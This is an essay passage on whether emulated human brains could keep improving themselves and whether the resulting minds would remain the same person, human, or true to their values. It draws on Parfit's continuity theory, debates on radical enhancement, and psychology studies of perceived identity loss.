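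The optimistic assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always produces a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to it, and gives the example of a 10% gain followed by gains of 5%, 2.5% and so on, which would compound to about 21%. He also points out that the result depends on how people measure intelligence, since gains that stay equal on one scale may shrink on another. IQ scores would be a poor measure because they rank people against one another and have no clear meaning far above the human range. The useful measure would be how much progress an emulation makes per subjective hour of research.

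Thinking faster shortens the wait between improvements without changing r. If each improvement takes ten subjective years of research and r is 0.7, ten improvements add about 32 points, and the total approaches 33 at any speed. Those ten take a century at human speed, 20 years at a speed factor of 5 and five weeks at 1,000.

Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, also shows that whether growth continues is separate from how fast it happens. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and their number doubled every two minutes because a small share emerged late. If they had all emerged at once, the same average would have doubled the number every tenth of a second. With an average below 1, the reaction would have died out in either case. Yudkowsky thinks a self-improving mind would probably either stop improving or improve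 very rapidly, though he doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium.

Speed would matter more if the gains shrank in a different pattern. Suppose the first improvement adds 10 points, the second adds half as much as the first, the third a third as much, the fourth a quarter, and so on. The total would grow without limit, but reaching 100 points would take 12,367 improvements. If each took ten subjective years, they would take about 25,000 outside years at a speed factor of 5 and 124 years at 1,000. A faster emulation wouldn't gain more from any single improvement, but it could reach a level that a slower one would never reach in practice.

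### What evidence there is about later gains

Nobody has measured r for any brain, but drug experiments suggest it would be low for tuning. The best stimulants gave people the equivalent of about 3 IQ points and didn't help them solve knapsack problems. An emulation tuned this way might work longer hours on its own brain without having better ideas about it. Once operators have found the best setting for a parameter, adjusting it again adds nothing unless something else in the brain has changed.

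Searching among variants can continue for longer, but its gains might shrink until it stops helping. In the earlier illustration, the best of 1,000 variants gained 3.8 points when the average alteration did 3 points of harm. If that harm grows by one point per generation as the emulation improves, the next three generations gain 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The search then stops helping, after a total gain of 9.2 points.

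Improved emulations could design better tests. Raising the correlation between test scores and true ability from 0.7 to 0.8 would bring the second generation's gain back to 3.8 points. But even a perfect test could keep the gain at about that level for only three generations after the first. To sustain that gain for longer, the emulations would have to find alterations that were more likely to help, which takes some understanding of the brain.

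Understanding could have a much higher r, because knowledge of one circuit can help researchers decipher others. If Hanson is right that brains reuse a few general routines, the gains might grow for several steps before the undiscovered routines ran out. There is little direct evidence for this. Researchers have used their understanding of a language model to make it more honest, but that improvement didn't help anyone find another.

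The Extropians, a futurist movement, discussed this problem on their mailing list in 1999. One member, Billy Brown, thought an emulated brain would be a huge mass of interconnected networks. He argued that a lone emulated person couldn't improve it much, and that many other people would have been emulated by the time that person finished a first crude change. Brown expected any system without a simple, rational internal structure to have a "much flatter enhancement curve (albeit still exponential)".

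Yudkowsky (1999), in *>H*, agreed, and thought the brain's low-level workings might be as hard to follow as a painting examined pixel by pixel. He suggested concentrating on the signals between parts of the brain, which might have a simpler format than the parts themselves. An emulated person could then add a new part without fully understanding the old ones. Yudkowsky proposed adapting the visual cortex, which neuroscientists understood fairly well, to perceive neurons, and using this new sense to find further improvements. He also proposed keeping backups and operating on a copy.

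This is a sensible way to look for a high r, because the first change would improve the skill that later ones require. But it depends on whether the signals between brain regions are simple. If they aren't, each new part might need its own long period of adjustment. Brown also didn't explain why a flatter curve should still be exponential. If a lack of internal simplicity reduces r from 1.3 to 1.1, progress slows but has no limit, whereas if it reduces r to 0.7, progress levels off.

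Evolution provides an argument for larger gains. Yudkowsky notes that human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and that later gains in our ancestors' intelligence didn't take evolution ten times as long as earlier ones. If improvements had been running out quickly, the later gains should have taken much longer. One objection is that much of the human advantage came from a single step, such as acquiring language, which let people accumulate knowledge. Yudkowsky replies that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have passed all the important steps already. That is reasonable, but evolution improved brains by growing new ones, whose parts developed together from the start. Its record is much stronger evidence that better brains are possible than that anyone could keep editing an adult one.

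Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely reason for repeated self-improvement to stop. Every generation of emulations would have to want to change itself again, or to make altered copies that might replace it. A person who volunteered for the first improvement might be horrified by the tenth, and a change that made someone a more careful scientist could also make them less willing to risk another.

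## When an improved emulation stops being the same person or a human mind

Before volunteering for a major improvement, an emulated person would probably want to know whether she would survive it. Her family might wonder whether they could still understand her, and her employer might care most about what she would want afterwards. An improvement can fail in any one of these respects without failing in the others.

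The operators of an emulated doctor called Anna could replace her memories, plans, tastes and habits with those of a colleague who shared her values. The result would be a human mind with Anna's values, but it wouldn't be Anna. They could also spend years teaching her to sense magnetic fields and follow six conversations at once. She might keep her memories, character and values, but no human mind works like that. Or they could adjust her reward circuits so that over a decade she came to care more about money than about patients. She would still be Anna and human, but her values would have changed.

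Some people would say that Anna died when her brain was scanned. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, and even they were divided on whether an emulation could count as reviving anyone. Whoever is right, people can still ask whether the improved emulation is the same person as it was before the improvement.

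### Parfit's test

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes survival in terms of direct psychological connections between a person at two times, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same belief, desire or character trait. Psychological connectedness is the holding of these connections, and it comes in degrees. Parfit calls it strong if someone has at least half as many connections with the day before as almost everybody ordinarily has, though he admits that nobody could define the threshold precisely.

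Strong connectedness can't be what makes someone the same person, because people lose it over time. A woman of 60 may share few memories or plans with herself at 20. But on every day in between, she was strongly connected to herself the day before. Parfit calls such an overlapping chain psychological continuity. On the view he calls the psychological criterion, a person today is the same as a past person if the two are continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is continuous with the past person.

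Versions of the criterion differ about which causes count. The narrow version accepts only normal causes, so radical and unwanted changes of character produced by tampering with the brain would break continuity. Under that version, an emulation couldn't be the original person, because its memories no longer depend on a living brain. Parfit prefers the two wider versions, of which one accepts any reliable cause and the other accepts any cause.

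Suppose each upgrade removes 5% of the remaining connections to the original Anna. After 14 upgrades, about 49% are left (0.95¹⁴). The table shows how much the result depends on the loss at each step.

| Connections kept at each upgrade | Left after 14 upgrades | Upgrades needed to leave less than half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 87% | 69 |
| 95% | 49% | 14 |
| 90% | 23% | 7 |
| 80% | 4% | 4 |

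The calculation assumes that each upgrade disturbs connections at random, regardless of whether earlier upgrades disturbed them. If all 14 upgrades disturbed the same 5% of the original connections, 95% would remain, compared with only 30% if each disturbed a different 5%.

Anna could approve 14 upgrades because each seemed harmless and still end up with less than half of her original connections. By Parfit's criterion she would be the same person if the upgrades came on different days, because each day's connectedness would stay far above the threshold. Even 100 upgrades on different days, which would leave 0.6% of the connections, wouldn't break the chain of connectedness. But if her operators installed all 14 in one day, the chain would break, even if the resulting mind were identical. It is hard to believe that her identity depends on the schedule. The days would presumably also have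 to be subjective days, which last 86 seconds for an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed.

People also lose connections in ordinary life. If an adult keeps half of them over 20 years, she loses about 3.4% a year, so one of Anna's upgrades would change her about as much as 18 months of living. Fourteen upgrades in a month would change her about as much as 20 years of living, with no time to get used to it. Over longer periods, ordinary change can be very large. Harris and colleagues (2016) traced 174 Scots whose teachers had rated their characters at age 14, and collected new ratings when they were 77. In the simplest analysis, none of the six traits at 14 predicted the same trait at 77, though this was partly because different people did the rating.

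Parfit thinks continuity and connectedness both matter, and so does whether the person values what has changed. He therefore doesn't conclude that someone with half the usual connections has half survived. He imagines hypnosis that removes his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his addiction to nicotine and his memories of a wretched life. He would lose many connections and be glad of it. The same 49% could therefore be a good outcome for one emulation and close to death for another.

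### Arguments about radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but opposes raising important abilities far beyond what any human can now achieve. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that some experiences are valuable to humans because of the kind of beings humans are, and that radically enhanced beings might no longer value them. Anna might love long dinners with old friends, for example, but find them tedious once she could predict most of what they would say. Agar also worries that radical enhancement would weaken the memories that tie people to their earlier lives.

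Growing up is an obvious counterexample. Most three-year-olds would be upset to learn that they will lose interest in their toys, but few adults wish they had stayed three. Agar could answer that children grow into a life their parents already share and can vouch for. The first improved emulations would have nobody to vouch for their new life, which is a good reason for them to be cautious. Later emulations would have less reason, because they could ask the first ones what it was like. Agar's objection would also matter less if Anna's friends were improving along with her.

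Bostrom makes the opposite case in *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). He calls a being posthuman if its healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. People already value better health, clearer thinking and deeper feeling, and he sees no reason why these should stop being valuable at the present human limit. By this definition, an emulation that never aged could be posthuman from the start, even if its brain worked exactly like the original. Whether a mind is still human therefore depends partly on whether people judge it by its abilities or by its organisation.

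Bostrom thinks a person could become posthuman and remain the same person under favourable conditions. The changes should be gradual, add to existing abilities without destroying them, and leave most memories and many basic desires in place. The person should choose each step freely and be able to fit it into the story of their life.

These conditions are sensible, but they could rule out some of the most valuable improvements, such as a redesign whose changes help only in combination and so couldn't be made gradually. Even if posthuman lives could be very good, as Bostrom argues, it doesn't follow that a particular person should become posthuman. If Anna didn't survive the change, it would benefit someone else.

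Susan Schneider, a philosopher of mind, thinks people know too little to be confident that they would survive being enhanced. In *Artificial You* (2019), she criticises patternism, the idea that a person is the pattern of information in their brain and survives wherever the pattern does. Two copies can't both be the original person, even if they have the same pattern. Enhancement also changes the pattern, and patternists haven't said how much it can change before the person is gone. Someone who signs up for a series of upgrades might therefore be unknowingly arranging their own death.

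*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) argues against the view that replacing neurons one at a time with artificial ones would preserve a person, but that destroying the brain and building an identical artificial one from a scan would not. It compares both procedures with a third, in which all the neurons are replaced at once. The third differs from scanning and copying only in where the new brain is, and from gradual replacement only in how long the process takes. If neither difference matters, either all three procedures preserve the person or none does.

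The same reasoning suggests that it wouldn't matter whether operators edited Anna while she was running or edited a saved file and restarted it, as long as the result was the same. It doesn't settle how large an edit she could survive, because Wiley and Koene compare different ways of making the same brain, and an upgrade makes a different one. Schneider's doubt about surviving an upgrade therefore remains. Parfit would reply that once people know how many connections remain and how good the new features are, there is no further fact about survival for them to worry about, but this reply works only if he is right about what a person is.

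Other philosophers emphasise whether people endorse their changes. In *Human Identity and Bioethics* (2005), David DeGrazia distinguishes numerical identity, which is being the same individual, from narrative identity, which is a person's own story of who they are. He argues that enhancements usually alter only narrative identity, and that changes people freely choose as part of their own plans can be an authentic way of creating themselves. But his theory of numerical identity is biological, so on his view an emulation would never have been the original person.

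An edit can itself produce the endorsement. If operators made Anna love money, she would probably approve of loving money. Asking her beforehand doesn't fully solve the problem. In a story by Parfit, a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to give it, even if he asks, because he says a man without his ideals would no longer be him. In middle age he asks her to consent. His earlier self rejects the change that his later self endorses, so endorsement alone can't decide between them.

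Emulations would have a better way to decide than either of those. An unaltered Anna could spend a month with an improved copy before agreeing to any further changes. She might discover that the copy was short-tempered with her patients, or that it was happier and kinder than she was. She would still have to decide whether she wanted to become like that, but after seeing what it involved.

### What people count as losing someone

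Many philosophers since John Locke have tied personal identity to memory, and early experiments partly supported them. *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I* describes how people tended to say that a man whose brain had been moved to another body was still himself if his memories survived, but not if they were lost.

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, compared memory with other parts of the mind. They gave 148 Americans one of five versions of a story about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after an accident. Participants rated the statement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 when the transplant had no mental effects and 2.7 when Jim could no longer recognise objects. It was 3.7 when he lost either his desires or the memories of his life, and 4.8 when he lost his moral conscience. Since 4 was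 neutral, only the loss of conscience made people lean towards saying he was no longer Jim.

In another of their experiments, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one trait, and rated how much the person would change on a scale from 0 to 100%. Moral traits averaged 61%, other personality traits 52% and memories 39%. Feldman and Wong successfully replicated the experiment in 2025, according to FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. But a person can change greatly without becoming someone else. The pill that removed psychopathy scored 74%, the highest of the moral traits, yet presumably few participants thought that the cured psychopath would no longer be the same person.

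Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied real changes by recruiting 248 people, mostly patients' spouses, from online support groups. The patients had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Participants rated how far the patient was still the same person underneath on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, although all three diseases disrupted daily life about equally.

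Moral change was by far the best predictor of lost identity. When other symptoms were equal, one standard deviation more of moral change was associated with 0.73 standard deviations more of perceived identity loss. Trouble with language had a small effect, and memory loss had none that the study could detect. Memory may still matter somewhat, because its estimated effect among the Alzheimer's patients alone was 0.28, about half that of moral change, though this estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant. The same relative rated both the patient's morals and identity, so grief or anger could have affected both answers.

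These studies mostly concern damage, and people may be less inclined to think that an improvement makes someone a different person. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, used the story of Gage, a railway worker who reportedly became cruel and unpleasant after an iron rod went through his head in 1848. Tobia told half of 140 participants about a kind man who became cruel after such an accident, and the other half about a cruel man who became kind. On a scale from 1 (the same person) to 7 (a different person), the man who got worse averaged 3.3 and the man who got better averaged 2.6. The difference is modest, and both averages are on the "same person" side of the scale.

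Tobia got a similar result with another 140 people, using the story of the Russian nobleman and a version in which a young opponent of socialism later wants to give his land away. The published statistics for that experiment don't quite agree, apparently because of misprints, so it adds less support. Both results may occur because people tend to think everybody's true self is morally good, a finding that Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) mention. A cruel man who becomes kind may then seem to have become himself. People might also be readier to regard Gage as the same man if he had consciously embraced his new character, as Jennifer Rowe suggested in the *Neuroethics* symposium on Tobia's later work.

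None of this settles whether anyone has actually survived. People who say that Gage was "no longer Gage" may be exaggerating, as people do when they say they aren't themselves before breakfast. Tobia also points out a dilemma. If the direction of a change, for better or worse, is irrelevant to identity, then people's judgements are poor evidence because they respond to it. If it is relevant, then a man's survival depends partly on whether he improved or got worse. That is odd, because the cruel Gage would still seem to have the same parents and owe the same debts.

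The experiments are more useful for predicting how families would react. Families would probably forgive an emulation for forgetting a holiday much more readily than for losing its conscience. They might also be too quick to accept a large improvement in character, even if few of the original connections remained.

### How each kind of improvement affects identity

Running Anna faster changes nothing in her program, so at first she would be the same person with a human mind and the same values. But she could change over the extra time she would live through. Parfit imagines people with everlasting bodies whose memories, plans and traits last only about 500 years. They would be continuous with their distant past but have no distinctive connection to it. At 1,000 times human speed, Anna would live through 500 subjective years in six months. Her husband, living at normal speed, might find after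 those six months that she no longer remembered him, even though nobody had edited her.

Tuning is unlikely to make a mind inhuman if the settings stay within the normal human range. A slightly higher learning rate or better concentration should also leave most connections in place. Even small changes to reward, fear or empathy are riskier, because they act on what a person wants. After brain stimulation, some carers have felt that the patient's personality had changed. Operators who want Anna's family to see her as the same person should worry more about changes in how she treats people than about changes in her attention span.

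Better memory could make Anna more connected to her past than any ordinary person. If she could still recall her twenties vividly after 500 subjective years, she would have kept many of the connections that Parfit's immortals lose. Deleting old memories to make room for new skills would weaken those connections. The effect of adding neurons is harder to judge. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, assumes that the risk to identity rises with the amount of brain tissue added, but doesn't test this. What the new neurons do probably matters more than how many there are. For example, a thousand neurons that altered what Anna found rewarding would change her more than a million that helped her remember names.

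Selecting among variants involves copying, which creates a problem even before anything is altered. If an improved Anna and an unaltered Anna are both running, both are continuous with the original, so by the psychological criterion neither is the same person as her. Parfit wouldn't find this very troubling, because he thinks having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival. Repeated selection is more worrying, because each generation can be strongly connected to its parent while connections to the first Anna dwindle. Selection can also cause value drift in traits nobody measures. The best-scoring variant might still have a fully human mind but share little else with the first Anna.

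Redesign could affect identity, humanity and values together, but it wouldn't have to. Giving Anna a built-in calculator would be a bit like giving her a very convenient phone. Adapting part of her visual cortex to perceive computer code would make her mind less human but could leave her memories and loyalties unchanged. Replacing the circuits she uses to plan or to decide what matters would put all three at risk.

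### Would brain-like systems soon replace emulations?

If emulations are easy to alter, human-like ones may not last long. The opening post of a forum thread, *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, argues that they might become obsolete almost as soon as they existed and be replaced by "neuromorphic" systems, which use brain-like parts without reproducing any particular person's brain.

The argument starts with an employer, "The Boss", who controls an emulation and wants it to concentrate better, cost less to run and enjoy whatever task is most profitable. Operators could alter what it found pleasant by changing the number of receptors on its neurons in ways that genes never would. They could also remove parts the job didn't need and add fast links to other software. Each change would make the emulation more productive and less like a human. The Boss would also prefer workers with no claim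 to be persons, because it could start and stop them without breaking any rules. Emulations that controlled their own programs might make similar changes voluntarily. The author concludes that there would be no lasting economy of human emulations, only one of neuromorphic computing.

This is a plausible account of what employers would want. Whether they could get it depends on whether emulations that are easy to change are also easy to improve, which the thread doesn't establish. Its author points out that people often keep functioning after a stroke destroys part of the brain. That shows a brain can survive some losses, but not that anyone would know which parts to remove to get a better accountant. The author expects cheap experiments, perhaps billions of them, to supply this knowledge quickly. At $8,000 per subjective hour, even 10,000 one-hour experiments would cost $80 million. The experiments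 would become affordable only if computing got much cheaper, and researchers would still have to work out what the results meant.

The conclusion also depends on how much alteration makes an emulation neuromorphic. The thread's definition covers emulations whose operators have altered or removed significant parts of the simulated brain, but nobody says that a student on Ritalin has stopped being human. If small changes count, the prediction is nearly certain to come true and not very interesting. If the word covers only minds that no longer work like a human's, the change requires redesign, which opacity could delay for a long time. In the meantime, employers might use many slightly adjusted people.

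Emulations might resist too. Many people would refuse a raise if it meant losing their love of music or of their children, and an emulation that owned its own program could refuse as well. Some clients might insist on a doctor or a judge who still thought and felt as humans do. The thread mentions regulators and protesters, mainly as risks for The Boss to avoid. Laws could protect emulations from alterations they hadn't agreed to, and continue to protect those that had been altered. If the law protected only recognisably human minds, employers would have a reason to alter their workers until they no longer qualified.

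Competition would weaken all of this resistance. A company might keep its unaltered staff out of loyalty or habit if altered workers were 1% more productive, but few companies could afford to if altered workers were ten times more productive. Workers might then agree to a long series of changes because each was small and the alternative was unemployment. Their choices would be free only in a limited sense, and the conditions Bostrom sets for surviving enhancement might not hold.

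The thread's author also allows that AI that owes little to the brain could become dominant first. Language models already do some of the work that employers might have wanted from emulations. If such AI did come first, The Boss would have little reason to turn people into neuromorphic workers. Most emulations might then be people who had chosen to be emulated for their own sake, and they would have more freedom to decide how much of themselves to keep.
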